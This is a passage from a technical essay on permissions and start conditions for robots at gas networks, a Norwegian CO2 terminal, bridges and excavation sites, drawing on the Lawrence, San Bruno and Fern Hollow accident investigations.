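| Two gauges, each ten times as reliable | 10% | Once in about 100,000 |

A third gauge of the same kind adds almost no protection. Cutting the fraction of failures the gauges share from 10 percent to 1 percent improves the result about ninefold, and the designer can do that with the same gauges by giving them separate pipes, power supplies and maintenance. The 10 percent figure is an assumption. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, covers methods for estimating the fraction at a particular plant.

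The calculation also treats failures as random, but neither accident was random. Once the crew in Lawrence cut off the cast-iron main, both regulators were certain to fail, so the shared fraction that afternoon was in effect 100 percent. Work on a network can create shared failures just when people or a robot are relying on the checks.

### Gauges in separate places

In Lawrence, a monitor regulator with its sensing line on the plastic main would have measured the rise in pressure and closed, even with the worker regulator wide open. If the company had attached both regulators' sensing lines to the cast-iron main, even a hundred metres apart, both regulators would still have failed.

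Working gauges elsewhere in Columbia Gas's network sent the first high-pressure alarms to a control room in Ohio at 4:04 and 4:05 p.m., but the staff there could only monitor the pressure and make phone calls. A technician reached Winthrop Avenue and shut off the regulators at 4:30, 33 minutes after the recorded pressure began to rise. By then all three fire departments were answering calls. A separate gauge therefore needs to be connected to a person or device that can cut the pressure.

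At San Bruno, gauges with their own power supply could have kept the valves from opening. The control room received correct high-pressure alarms three minutes after the valves opened, but the valves did not respond to those readings. Separate gauges would not have found the bad seam, since every gauge on the line could have been correct and still shown less than 400 psi. If the pressure had stayed at its usual level, the pipe might have lasted beyond that evening, but the flaw would have kept growing.

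### Comparing unlike quantities

If a valve opens and more gas enters a pipe, the pressure in that pipe should recover. At Winthrop Avenue the valves opened and the flow rose sharply, but the measured pressure kept falling. A controller that compared valve position, flow and pressure could have concluded that the gauge was not on the pipe the controller was filling, or that the pipe had burst. In either case it should stop adding gas. The technician who arrived at 4:30 made the same comparison after hearing how much gas was passing through.

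The same pattern can appear on a freezing morning when customers draw more gas than the station can supply, and shutting the valve then would cut off their heating. It may therefore be better for a regulator to hold the valve where it is and call a person. A robot can stop work with much less disruption.

A comparison at Milpitas would have had to keep working when the power failed. Industrial transmitters commonly send 4 milliamperes for the lowest pressure in their range and 20 for the highest, so a controller can treat zero current as a sign that the instrument has failed. This detects a complete power cut without an extra sensor. It is less reliable when the supply drops to 7 volts, because the transmitter may still send a plausible current.

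The NTSB recommended that PG&E consider software that calculates the expected pressures and flows along a line and raises an alarm when the measurements differ. At San Bruno, it would have helped mainly after the rupture, when staff needed 42 minutes to say with confidence that Line 132 had broken. One of the gauges they might have used was on a smaller pipe that branched off the line, so its readings after the rupture did not show the pressure in Line 132. Before the rupture, the software could have flagged the unexpected pressure rise but not the weak pipe, because a weak pipe gives the same readings as a strong one at the same pressure and flow.

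### Rechecking after a change

A review of every gauge and limit that depended on the cast-iron main would have caught the Lawrence error if someone had checked the actual pipes. A review based on the company's digital map would have missed it, because the map didn't show the sensing lines. The crew could also have tested for the error by closing the bypass valves and waiting before cutting the pipe, while a technician at the station watched the sensed pressure. When it fell, they could have reopened the valves and reconnected the sensing lines to the live network. The NTSB similarly recommended monitoring the pressure throughout such work and stationing people where they can shut the system down.

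At San Bruno this remedy would have caught both the defective pipe and the electrical work that triggered the accident. PG&E installed the pipe in 1956, when it moved part of the line. A pressure test after that change would probably have broken the pipe while it was full of water, whereas a review of the drawings would have wrongly confirmed that it was seamless. The electrical work in 2010 was a temporary change. The permission form for it warned that the terminal would not function normally, but gave no explanation and left the sequence of operations blank. The NTSB concluded that with a proper assessment, staff might have lowered the upstream pressure or locked the valves in position beforehand.

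A change to the pipe, the gauges or their power supply should suspend a robot's permission until someone has rechecked the limits. Deciding which changes count is difficult, because gas companies work on their networks every day and the robots would hardly ever run if any job anywhere suspended every permission. PHMSA's advisers met the same problem when they discussed how companies should review changes that affect pressure protection. ITS summarised the discussion as "if everything is significant, then nothing is significant."

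A workable rule needs a list of what each check depends on: the pipe its gauge is attached to, its power source, and the record or test its limit is based on. For the Winthrop Avenue regulators, the first entry would have been the cast-iron main under South Union Street, and a work order to abandon that main would have matched that entry.

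## Inspection robots at a carbon dioxide terminal

An out-of-date record also contributed to a much smaller accident, in which a robot fell into a ditch at Northern Lights, a terminal on the west coast of Norway. Ships bring liquid carbon dioxide there from industrial sites, and since August 2025 the operators have been injecting it into a reservoir 2,600 metres beneath the seabed, according to MarineLink's *Northern Lights CCS Fleet Set for Next Stage*. The energy company Equinor runs the terminal for a joint venture with Shell and TotalEnergies. Nobody normally works on site, and the control room is half an hour away. In November 2024 Equinor installed a four-legged inspection robot, an ANYmal D from the Swiss company ANYbotics, and named it Roberta.

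### What the robot inspects

The robot measures carbon dioxide in the air and warns operators of dangerous levels. The gas is about 1.5 times as dense as air, so a leak can collect in low places and suffocate anyone who enters. The robot also patrols the harbour perimeter and makes routine rounds that would otherwise require someone to travel to the site, according to ANYbotics' *ANYmal deployed at Northern Lights CCS Facility*. Its camera reads gauges and valve positions, and Equinor's software uses video to estimate how much oil is left in a pump's sight glass, according to Offshore Technology. The robot was still on patrol in May 2026, according to Infobae's *Encuentran una nueva utilidad para los perros robot* (2026).

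None of this involves touching the plant, but an inspection robot can still do harm by missing a leak. A gas sensor needs time to respond, and ANYbotics' *Release 26.06* lets a site shorten the wait. By default the software uses T90, the time a reading takes to reach 90 percent of its final value. The new option uses T50, the time to reach half. For a sensor that approaches its final value exponentially,

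$$\frac{T_{50}}{T_{90}} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 10} \approx 0.30,$$

so the robot can move on after less than a third of the time. ANYbotics warns that the measurements are less precise. That is acceptable for finding out whether there is a leak, but a poor basis for deciding whether a person may enter.

### How a mission reaches the robot

Operators use Flotilla, their main point of access to robots at several facilities, according to Equinor's *Flotilla*. At Northern Lights they can control and watch the robot from their phones. Equinor plans the missions with its digital twin, a computer model of the site and its equipment. Within two weeks of deployment, the robot had run a Flotilla mission without on-site supervision. Operators now create missions themselves.

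The *Flotilla backend* on GitHub defines three user roles: read-only, user and administrator. Two of these roles may stop, pause or resume a mission or send the robot to its dock, but only one may start a mission directly.

Equinor's other program, ISAR (Integration and Supervisory control of Autonomous Robots), sends missions to individual robots and monitors them. The published accounts of Roberta mention only Flotilla, but Equinor develops the two programs to work together, so ISAR probably handles Roberta's missions too.

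A mission is a list of tasks. In the example in the *ISAR* 2.7.2 documentation on PyPI, a task gives the robot a place to stand, a direction to face, a point to aim at and a type of recording, such as an image. The example contains no conditions for starting or stopping.

### What ISAR enforces

To connect a robot, an engineer writes a software package that must implement ISAR's interface. The package should also have a settings file that sets two variables, CAPABILITIES and ROBOT_MODEL. CAPABILITIES records what the robot is able to do, not what it is allowed to do. It is part of the robot's software, and the documentation does not link it to a place, a time or a work permit.

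The documentation does not specify what happens when a mission requires a capability that is not on the list. ISAR could refuse the whole mission, skip the task, or pass it to the robot and let it fail there. Refusal is the safest, because the operator finds out before the robot leaves its dock. Skipping would be the worst for a gas patrol, since the mission could appear complete without any gas measurements.

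A site can find out by sending such a mission to a simulated robot. Equinor supplies one for this kind of test, *isar-robot*, with settings that make its tasks fail on purpose, including the return home. Many safety responses send the robot home, so engineers need to know what the system does when the robot cannot get there.

The documentation is clearer about when a mission can start. ISAR contains a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and allows only certain moves between them. A mission can start when the robot is at home, waiting for its next mission or on its way home, but not while it is carrying out another mission, paused or stopping. This prevents two operators from sending the robot to two places at once, though the states don't cover conditions in the plant.

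ISAR also checks that each request has an unexpired digital token carrying a role called Mission.Control. This check was off by default in the 2024 documentation, GitHub's *ISAR*. It is now on by default, though a site can still switch it off. The token corresponds to the permission term $V_r(a,t)$ in the general rule, but it does not depend on the action $a$, because anyone with the role can request any mission.

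### Battery, pressure and location

ISAR's documentation mentions no check on the battery, pressure or whether a location is safe. ANYbotics describes several of these checks in the robot's own software, and Equinor's *Releases* lists one that the company added to Flotilla in September 2024.

| Condition | Software | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Battery below 15% before a mission (default) | ANYmal | Mission does not start |
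| Battery at 5–10% | ANYmal | Robot goes to the nearest dock |
| Battery below 5% | ANYmal | Robot lies down and sleeps until someone charges it |
| Mission fails and nobody intervenes for 5 minutes | ANYmal | Robot lies down and sleeps |
| Battery or pressure outside safe limits | Flotilla | Robot goes home |

The 15 percent rule has the same weakness as the 20 percent rule for live-line robots. A robot that starts a long round at 15 percent charge can use only 5 percentage points before it turns back.

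The pressure in Flotilla's check is almost certainly the gas pressure inside the robot's body, which matters for robots that work near explosive gas. The check does not protect the robot or anyone else from a leaking pipe.

Where a check runs also matters, because Flotilla depends on a network connection, whereas the robot's own battery responses should work without one. Oil & Gas Journal's *Ground robots head offshore* (2022) describes an early ten-day offshore test in which communication and hardware failures kept a robot out of action a quarter of the time.

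There is little evidence on location. Exceeds AI, which publishes automated summaries of programmers' work, reports that an Equinor developer added "area verification" to Flotilla's scheduling in December 2024, but does not explain the feature. If the check compares the robot's area with the mission's, it would stop a mission meant for another part of the site but would not detect a new hazard in the correct area.

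### The ditch

Magnus Rørvik Brandtzæg, a senior technology manager at Equinor, told Offshore Technology that Roberta once tripped and fell into a ditch. People had cordoned off the ditch, but nobody had yet added it to the robot's mission. He did not give a date or mention any damage.

As far as this account shows, the robot broke no rule. It was allowed to walk, and neither the battery level nor the state machine relates to ditches. The cordon, like a spoken bay warning in a substation, could only warn people.

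Suppose Flotilla had a rule that every route must stay at least a distance $m$ from every closed area. If $Z$ is the list of closed areas that people have entered, the start condition is

$$\forall z \in Z:\ d(\text{route}, z) \ge m.$$

With the ditch missing, $Z$ could be empty, and every route would pass the check, as any request to open a substation breaker does. Treating missing data as a failed check does not help, because the software would also hold an empty list if the site had no hazards.

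Each confirmation of the list therefore needs to expire. Northern Lights normally has no staff on site, so most new ditches and cordons will appear when people visit. Equinor could suspend the robot's missions whenever somebody enters the site, until that person has confirmed which areas are closed. The margin $m$ also matters, because a robot that trips beside a ditch can fall in even if its planned route avoids the ditch.

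The robot may need to enter some cordoned areas, however. Equinor is looking into using it to watch high-pressure pump tests so that operators can stay clear. Each closure entry therefore has to specify whether it applies to people, robots or both.

The robot's map needs the same care. ANYmal robots follow connections between waypoints, and Release 26.06 can connect a new waypoint to the others automatically. The operator then doesn't have to draw each connection, but can more easily skip checking the ground in between. The same release changed how the robot walks, and ANYbotics recommends watching the first few missions after the upgrade because the robot may approach narrow spaces differently. A software update can therefore make an earlier route check out of date.

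If a robot falls into a ditch, someone has to retrieve it. Leaking carbon dioxide would collect in a ditch at this site, so that person should test the air before climbing in.

### Certification for explosive gas

Carbon dioxide does not burn, so Roberta does not need explosion protection for it. But most of Equinor's sites handle oil and gas, where a spark or hot surface could ignite a leak. European rules called ATEX divide such places into zones. Explosive gas is present for long periods in zone 0, occasionally in normal operation in zone 1, and rarely and briefly in zone 2.

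ANYbotics makes another version, ANYmal X, for zones 1 and 2. Equinor tried it for five weeks at its Kårstø gas plant in 2023. Industry EMEA's *Robot management software integrates explosion-proof quadrupeds* reported in 2026 that prototypes had been used and that the robot would go on sale later that year. ANYbotics' *ANYmal X Technical Specifications* gives the robot's marking as "Ex db eb ib op is pxb sb IIB T4 Gb". A handout from Festo, which makes automation equipment, explains several of these codes, and the rest are standard.

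| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| db | Housing contains any explosion inside it |
| eb | Extra measures prevent sparks and hot surfaces |
| ib | Circuits carry too little energy to ignite gas |
| op is | Light beams, such as a laser scanner's, are too weak to ignite gas |
| pxb | Gas under pressure inside the housing keeps explosive gas out |
| sb | Special protection that the certifier assesses individually |
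| IIB | Covers gases such as propane and ethylene, but not hydrogen |
| T4 | No surface exposed to the gas gets hotter than 135°C |
| Gb | Suitable for zone 1 |

These limits are built into the hardware, like the clutch on Hunterstown's racking robots. If a planner sends the robot into a gas cloud by mistake, the housing still keeps any spark inside.

The hardware cannot check all of the certificate's conditions, though. The certificate covers temperatures from 0 to 40°C, and frost is common in a Norwegian winter, so a site there has to make the outdoor temperature a start condition. The list of permitted places has to reflect the hydrogen exclusion.

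The pressure of the nitrogen inside the robot's body also needs monitoring. If it falls too far, explosive gas can get in and reach parts that might ignite it. Sending the robot home then keeps those parts powered while it walks through the hazardous area, but switching it off there means people have to go in to recover it. The robot should therefore turn back while the pressure is still high enough to protect it, and cut its power if the pressure falls below that level.

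### When robots turn valves

Equinor wants its robots to do more than inspect, and has piloted robots for welding and sandblasting at its Mongstad site. In late 2021 its partner TotalEnergies deployed a tracked robot with an arm for simple jobs such as turning valves at an unmanned site, according to Oil & Gas Journal. Adding an arm to a robot like ANYmal X would require a new assessment, because a metal tool that strikes rusty steel can make a spark outside the robot's housing.

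Under water, Equinor uses Hydrone-R, a drone made by the Italian company Saipem that recharges at a seabed station. It mainly inspects equipment and looks for leaks. Brandtzæg expects underwater drones to turn valves in future, which remotely operated vehicles do now. In October 2026 Equinor opened a test centre for such machines at Kårstø, with test areas 25, 140 and 250 metres deep, according to Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Launches Marine Robotics Test Center for Offshore Ops (Video)*.

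If the action list contained only "turn valve", without naming the valve, the drone would be allowed to turn any valve it could reach. Turning the wrong one could shut down a well or let oil into a pipe that a crew has opened. An equally broad entry for a camera does little harm, because photographing the wrong valve only wastes a few minutes.

Each entry would need to name one valve, the direction to turn it, its final position and a torque limit based on what the valve stem can bear. The drone would have to confirm the valve's identity on the spot. The start conditions would include the pressure on both sides of the valve and the positions of neighbouring valves, information the control room has but the drone may not. ISAR's example task has a tag that could identify the valve, but no field for direction, torque or speed.

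Speed needs a limit because stopping a moving liquid suddenly creates a pressure surge. If a valve closes before a pressure wave can travel to the far end of the pipe and back, the surge is

$$\Delta p = \rho\, c\, \Delta v,$$

where $\rho$ is the liquid's density, $c$ the speed of the wave and $\Delta v$ the drop in flow speed. For water that flows at 2 metres per second, with a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second, the surge is 24 bar. In a 10-kilometre pipe the wave takes about 17 seconds to return, so any faster closure produces the full surge. Closing the valve steadily over a minute reduces it to about 7 bar. A drone could stay within its torque limit throughout and still damage the pipe by turning the valve too fast.

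The safe state is also harder to choose. If the drone stops halfway through closing a valve, fast flow through the narrow gap can wear the valve away. The drone should finish closing some valves but return others to their original position, so the entry has to specify which action applies.

The control room may be unable to step in quickly. Hydrone-R can travel more than 10 kilometres on its own. Over that distance an underwater link would normally use sound, which takes about 13 seconds for the round trip. By the time an operator saw the pressure rise and sent a stop command, a fast closure could be complete. The drone therefore has to measure the pressure and apply the stop condition itself. Its permission should be a lease that expires even if no message arrives.

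## Robots that press on bridges, and how a bridge is judged sound

A valve stem has a known strength, so an engineer can set a torque limit for a drone that turns it. The strength of an old bridge is harder to establish because rust and traffic weaken its parts at different rates. A designer who lets a robot act only if structural integrity is confirmed still has to specify who confirms it and what counts as confirmation.

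### Probes, magnets and grit

Some drones hold an ultrasonic probe against steel to measure how thick it is. The probe sends a pulse of sound into the plate and times the echo from the far side. If sound travels through steel at $c$, about 5,900 metres per second, and the echo takes a time $\tau$, the thickness is

$$d = \frac{c\,\tau}{2}.$$

The echo from a 10-millimetre plate returns after about 3.4 microseconds. The probe has to stay flat against the surface, usually with gel under it, because air blocks the sound.

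An ordinary drone pushes sideways by leaning. A drone of mass $m$ that holds its height while leaning at an angle $\theta$ pushes with a force of $mg\tan\theta$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 5-kilogram drone that leans 10 degrees pushes with about 9 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. If the probe slips into a corrosion hole, nothing resists the push, and the drone moves about 20 centimetres towards the steel in half a second. The drone therefore needs a stop condition for too little force as well as one for too much. In both cases, the safe response is to level out and back away.

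Climbing robots cling to steel with magnets. On a vertical face, friction has to carry the robot's weight, so the magnets must pull with at least $mg/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. With $\mu = 0.3$, a 10-kilogram robot needs about 330 newtons, more than three times its weight. Paint and rust weaken the pull by separating the magnets from the steel, and loose rust also reduces friction. A sensor that measures only the pull would not detect the loss of friction. A robot with feet can test for both problems by pulling sideways on each new foothold, with more force than the climb will require, while its other feet hold. If the new foot slips, the robot should stay where it is, with a tether to catch it if it falls.

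The robots on Sydney Harbour Bridge blast the steel with grit to remove old paint and rust. A team at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) began developing them with the state road agency in 2006. The work exposes people to lead paint and fine dust, and traffic makes the bridge vibrate. According to UTS (2020), the two robots, Rosie and Sandy, each weigh 25 kilograms. They map the steel in three dimensions and calculate where to place the nozzle. When they are ready, they prompt a person, who presses the "blast" button. Digital Trends reports that workers first set the robots up in a confined area, because the jet can cut through clothes and skin.

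The button lets a person decide when the robot starts, but this helps only if the person checks that the area is empty before responding to the prompt. UTS's account gives no force limit and no stop condition. A blasting robot needs at least two stop conditions. The jet should shut off if anyone enters the area or if the nozzle stalls, because a stalled nozzle strips the paint and then wears away the steel.

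### The whole bridge and the spot

A force limit like the one in the draft Chinese standard for power robots needs two values on a bridge, one for the whole structure and one for the spot the robot touches.

A drone that pushes with 9 newtons makes no difference to a bridge that carries 20-tonne trucks, each of which exerts more than 20,000 times that force. But the same push could knock a loose piece of concrete onto a path below, because a bridge that is strong overall can still have weak spots.

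A probe can also find full thickness at hundreds of places on a bridge that is about to fall, because the weak part is somewhere else. A robot's start conditions therefore need to cover both local thickness and the soundness of the whole bridge, and how much each matters depends on the machine. A drone puts no weight on the bridge, but a truck that lowers a robot arm over the railing may weigh 20 tonnes or more, so the truck and its operators need the whole bridge to be sound.

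### Who decides that a bridge is sound

In the United States, inspectors rate the main parts of a bridge from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), largely by eye. They also grade many bridges element by element, from condition state 1 (good) to 4 (severe). Engineers call a steel part fracture-critical if it carries tension and has no backup, so that the bridge would probably collapse if it broke. Inspectors must examine these parts from within arm's length. An engineer then calculates a load rating, the weight of traffic that the bridge can safely carry in its present condition.

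A bridge stays open unless someone closes it, and none of these steps certifies that it is sound. The power to close a bridge is divided. The city of Pittsburgh owned the Fern Hollow Bridge and was responsible for inspecting and repairing it. The city used inspectors hired by Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT. PennDOT could close the bridge or restrict the weight of vehicles, but had no other way to make the city repair it. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) supervises PennDOT but has no authority over the city.

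### Fern Hollow

At about 6:37 a.m. on 28 January 2022, the 447-foot (136-metre) Fern Hollow Bridge fell about 100 feet into a park. A bus and four cars were on it, and a fifth car drove off the edge after the collapse began. Two people suffered serious injuries and nobody died. Traffic was lighter than usual because snow had delayed the start of school.

The NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) traces the collapse to one steel plate that tied together the two sides of the south-west leg near its foot. The bridge was made of weathering steel, which needs no paint if it can dry out, because it forms a dense layer of rust that protects the metal underneath. Clogged drains sent water down the legs, where it collected with debris, so the protective layer never formed there and the steel rusted through.

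Inspectors recorded corrosion holes of up to 2 by 4 inches in the south-west leg in 2005, and by 2015 there were holes a foot square. From 2007 on, every report except the one for 2014 recommended repairing the legs. Inspectors gave these repairs priority 2, which made them due within 24 months, but the city never did them. It did deal with the few items in the two most urgent categories, including a missing or damaged weight-limit sign.

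| Check | Result at Fern Hollow | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating of girders and legs | 4, "poor" | The evidence supported 3 or 2 |
| Grade for the legs alone, 2019 to 2021 | 4, "severe" | This calls for a structural review, and nobody carried one out |
| Close inspection of fracture-critical parts | Covered girders and floor beams | The plan omitted the legs |
| Load rating, 2014 | 26 US tons (23.6 tonnes) | The correct result was under 3 tons |

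The legs were missing from the plan because the engineer who signed it in 2016 believed they were entirely in compression, but parts of them, including the plate that failed, were in tension. As a result, inspectors did not consistently examine the legs up close, and the holes did not receive priority 0, which requires action within seven days. A robot following the same plan would have skipped the plate too, however good its sensors were.

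The inspectors also measured the steel without first cleaning off the rust, which makes the remaining metal seem thicker than it is. But the NTSB doubts that accurate measurements would have changed the city's response, since the city had not repaired even the holes it knew about.

### Three errors in a load rating

An engineering firm calculated the 26-ton limit in 2014, after inspectors asked for an urgent analysis because the braces between the legs had deteriorated. In simplified form, with the safety factors left out, the rating for a given truck is

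$$RF = \min_{m}\ \frac{C_m - D_m}{L_m}.$$

For each part $m$ of the bridge, $C_m$ is the force it can carry, $D_m$ is the force the bridge's own weight puts on it, and $L_m$ is the force the truck adds. The truck may cross if the rating factor $RF$ is at least 1. The weakest part sets the rating, so leaving a part out can raise the rating but never lower it. Ratings in 2000 and 2003 left out the legs, and the 2014 rating left out the plate that failed.

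The firm also made three errors about the parts it did include.

The firm assumed 3 inches of asphalt on the road, but there was almost twice as much. Using the actual thickness, the FHWA calculated that the bridge's own weight was 17.2 percent greater than the firm had assumed. For example, if a part can carry 130 units, the bridge's weight uses 100 and a truck adds 25, then $RF$ is 1.2. If the bridge's weight uses 117.2 units instead, only 12.8 are left for traffic, and $RF$ falls to 0.51.

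The firm also overestimated how well the legs resisted buckling. In the simplest formula, a column of length $l$ and stiffness $EI$ buckles at a load of

$$P = \frac{\pi^2 EI}{(kl)^2},$$

where $k$ is lower the more firmly the surrounding structure holds the column's ends. The firm used a $k$ that was right only while the braces worked. By 2014 cables had replaced their function, and cables hold a leg much less firmly. Illustratively, raising $k$ from 0.65 to 1 reduces the buckling load by 58 percent.

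The third error was averaging the missing steel over the whole length of each leg. Suppose a plate 10 metres long and 12 millimetres thick has rusted to 3 millimetres along a 30-centimetre stretch. Its average thickness is still 11.7 millimetres, a loss of about 2 percent, even though it has lost three-quarters of its thickness where it will break. Averaging is acceptable for estimating how a leg behaves as a whole, but it treats good steel in one place as making up for missing steel in another.

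The NTSB found that correcting any one of these errors would have lowered the rating. Correcting all three would have brought it below 3 tons, the level at which the rules require closure. The bus on the bridge weighed 21.9 tons, which was within the posted limit.

The errors would have mattered much less if the steel had been sound. According to the NTSB's computer model, legs without corrosion could have carried ordinary legal traffic even with 6 inches of asphalt, while the corroded leg could not do so even with 3. As at San Bruno, the actual structure was weaker than the one on paper.

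Other bridges besides Fern Hollow had doubtful load ratings. For its 2022 assessment, the FHWA reviewed a small sample of 19 Pennsylvania bridges and found seven load ratings that were inaccurate, rested on invalid assumptions or lacked important documentation. After the Fern Hollow collapse, Pittsburgh recalculated the ratings of its own bridges, closed one in February 2023 and restricted lanes on two more.

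### What a robot would have been told

On the morning of the collapse, a robot's controller could have confirmed that the bridge was open, that it had a load rating and that inspectors had visited within the past five months.

A stricter start condition, based on data that already existed, could have barred robots from working on any bridge with a part graded "severe" until an engineer had completed a structural review. Fern Hollow would have failed that check from September 2019, more than two years before it collapsed. PennDOT now has inspectors confirm on a signed checklist that they cleaned the steel before measuring it and that any structural review the grades call for has taken place.

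The rating threshold for barring robots from a bridge needs to be set carefully. About 7 percent of American bridges have an overall rating of 4 or lower, and most of them are safe to use, sometimes with a weight limit. Barring robots from all of these bridges would keep them from working where inspection is most useful.

### How many cracks inspectors find

The inspectors at Fern Hollow saw the damage, but inspectors often miss smaller defects, such as cracks that start at welds and rivet holes under repeated traffic loads.

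The first large American study of this question was the FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I*, from 2001. In one of its tests, 44 working inspectors examined part of a highway bridge in Virginia from a lift. The researchers had identified seven crack-like marks at welds. The inspectors should have made 304 examinations of these places, and they reported a mark in 12 of those examinations, or 3.9 percent. They wrongly reported marks at 0.6 percent of the good welds.

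The 3.9 percent figure is often too harsh a measure of inspectors. The researchers later tested the seven marks with dye and magnetic particles, found no response, and concluded that the marks were unlikely to be real cracks. The bolts on the same bridge are fairer evidence. Three connections had nuts at least 4 millimetres clear of the plate, and inspectors reported them in 24 percent of examinations.

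*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) tested 30 trained inspectors on cracks of known size and position. At Purdue University, the researchers hung steel specimens 25 feet above the ground on a frame built to resemble a bridge. The painted specimens had 70 cracks, from half an inch to 5⅜ inches long (13 to 137 millimetres). The inspectors worked from a lift, with braces in their way and a wooden deck overhead that shaded the steel.

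The inspectors found 65 percent of the cracks on average, but individual scores ranged from 31 to 86 percent. They also averaged 90 false reports each, about two for every real crack they found, and the number ranged from 14 to 268. A 1-inch crack had a 50 percent chance of being detected, and a crack had to be 5½ inches long for the chance to reach 90 percent. More experienced inspectors did slightly worse.

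Eleven inspectors also looked at the frame from the ground, as they would on a routine visit, and found 4 percent of the cracks. Some of the cracks were impossible to see from there. On specimens of weathering steel, the material used at Fern Hollow, the same inspectors found 11 percent of the cracks from the lift. That figure is probably too low for real bridges, because rust had grown over the test cracks, while traffic keeps real cracks moving and their surfaces fresh.

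Drones can bring a camera close to a bridge without a lift. In *Benchmarking Unmanned Aerial Systems-Assisted Inspection of Steel Bridges for Fatigue Cracks* (2021), Dorafshan, Campbell and colleagues compared drone-assisted inspections with hands-on ones. Both detected cracks at comparable rates, but the hands-on inspections were more accurate. Inspectors' earlier experience with drones affected the results. On an in-service bridge in Idaho, a drone's images showed the marker lines that inspectors had drawn around known cracks, but not the cracks.

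Software that searches the images for cracks has so far seldom been applied to steel. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Suggested Research* (2024) reports that most AI models for bridges detect cracks and broken surfaces in concrete, and advises owners to treat them as one more tool for inspectors. In *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence*, a project that runs until September 2027, California's transport department (Caltrans) still described inspection by eye as the usual method for steel in 2026. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) measures AI the way Campbell and colleagues measured people, by the chance of detection at each crack length. A designer would need that figure before letting a model's result count as a start condition.

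### What a pass is worth

A robot's controller receives only the verdict, so the designer needs to know how often a part that passed is cracked anyway. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 2 percent of parts are cracked, inspection finds 80 percent of the cracked ones, and it wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{cracked}\mid\text{passed}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.20}{0.02 \times 0.20 + 0.98 \times 0.95} \approx 0.0043.$$

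Out of 1,000 parts, 20 are cracked, and inspectors miss 4 of them. They pass 931 of the 980 sound parts, so 4 of the 935 parts that pass, or about 0.4 percent, are cracked. Of the 65 parts that inspectors flag, only 16 are cracked.

A 0.4 percent chance of a missed crack may be acceptable for a robot that touches one part, but the chances add up across a whole bridge. If a bridge has 50 parts that must all be sound, all 50 have passed, and cracks occur independently, the chance that at least one is cracked is $1 - (1 - 0.0043)^{50}$, or about 19 percent. The table repeats the calculation with the two detection rates that Campbell and colleagues measured from the lift, keeping the other assumptions.

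| Share of cracked parts that inspection finds | Cracked, among parts that passed | At least one cracked, among 50 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4% | 19% |
| 65% (painted steel) | 0.7% | 31% |
| 11% (weathering steel) | 1.9% | 61% |
| No inspection | 2.0% | 64% |

A bridge with a cracked part is not necessarily about to fall, because many cracks grow slowly and many parts have backups. But a pass from an inspection with an 11 percent detection rate is hardly more useful than no inspection.

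A second inspection helps if the two inspectors miss different cracks. In the illustrative case, 0.4 percent of the parts that pass one inspection are cracked, and a second inspection would cut that to about 0.1 percent of the parts that pass both. The trial at Purdue suggests that inspectors often miss the same cracks. All 30 inspectors missed three of the 70 cracks, one of which was 3¼ inches long. That would almost never happen if each inspector had an independent 65 percent chance of finding each crack. Some cracks are hard to see, which is a common-cause failure that adding inspectors will not fix. An ultrasonic or magnetic test may find them because it does not depend on sight.

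### When the robot collects the evidence

A robot sent to find out whether a bridge is sound can never start if it may touch the bridge only after someone has confirmed the bridge is sound. Exempting inspection robots from this condition would solve the problem, but it would also let a heavy machine press on a part that nobody has examined.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that regulators discussed at a workshop in Manchester. Two underwater robots inspect the poles that hold up a pier, first by camera and then by pinching each pole with a gripper. The poles may be wood, concrete, steel or iron. The pinch is meant to show whether wood is sound or rotten, but a pinch that is harmless to sound wood may crush rotten wood. A robot returns to the surface if its battery runs low or a fault occurs,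 but it would have to open its gripper first.

A workable start condition asks for less than proof of soundness. Let $R_{\min}$ be the force that the spot could bear if it were in the worst condition that the evidence so far allows. The robot may apply a force $F$ if

$$\gamma F \le R_{\min},$$

where $\gamma$ is a safety factor greater than 1. Photographing the spot applies no force, so it needs no evidence about strength. If the images show no hole or loose material, $R_{\min}$ may be high enough for a 9-newton probe. If the probe then finds 10 millimetres of steel, $R_{\min}$ rises again and may allow a climber or a heavier tool. A thin reading lowers it, and the robot stops there.

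Heavy corrosion reverses this order, because inspectors can't measure the steel properly until the rough work of cleaning it down to bare metal is done. A crew can reduce the danger by closing the bridge and the ground below it while the robot cleans, so that a mistake may damage the steel but won't hurt anyone on or under the bridge.

If a probe finds less steel than the load rating assumed, backing the robot away does not protect the people still crossing the bridge. The load rating should lapse, and the owner should stop or restrict traffic until an engineer has recalculated the rating with the new thickness.

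## An excavator whose permission can be withdrawn mid-task

A robot's permission can lapse while its arm is moving, and a machine as heavy as an excavator is difficult to stop at that point. Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, from Tampere University in Finland and three Korean universities, simulated a 30-tonne excavator whose operator can withdraw permission at any time. They published the study, *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, in October 2026. A language model proposes each piece of work, and a separate program, the gateway, determines whether the machine may do it.

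### Digging near buried lines

An excavator can tear open a buried gas pipe or cable. The Common Ground Alliance, an American damage-prevention group, gathered 221,717 reports of damage to buried lines in the United States and Canada in 2025, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025*. Before digging, a contractor should request a ticket, which prompts the owners of buried lines to mark them. The ticket covers a stated area and expires.

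Contractors who had not given notice caused 22.3 percent of the damage. Another 3.0 percent came from digging outside the ticket's area and 2.2 percent from digging after the ticket had expired. Software that stopped an excavator from digging without a current ticket for the exact place could in principle prevent this 27.5 percent. It would not prevent another 27.6 percent, where the marks were missing or wrong, because the ticket would still be valid.

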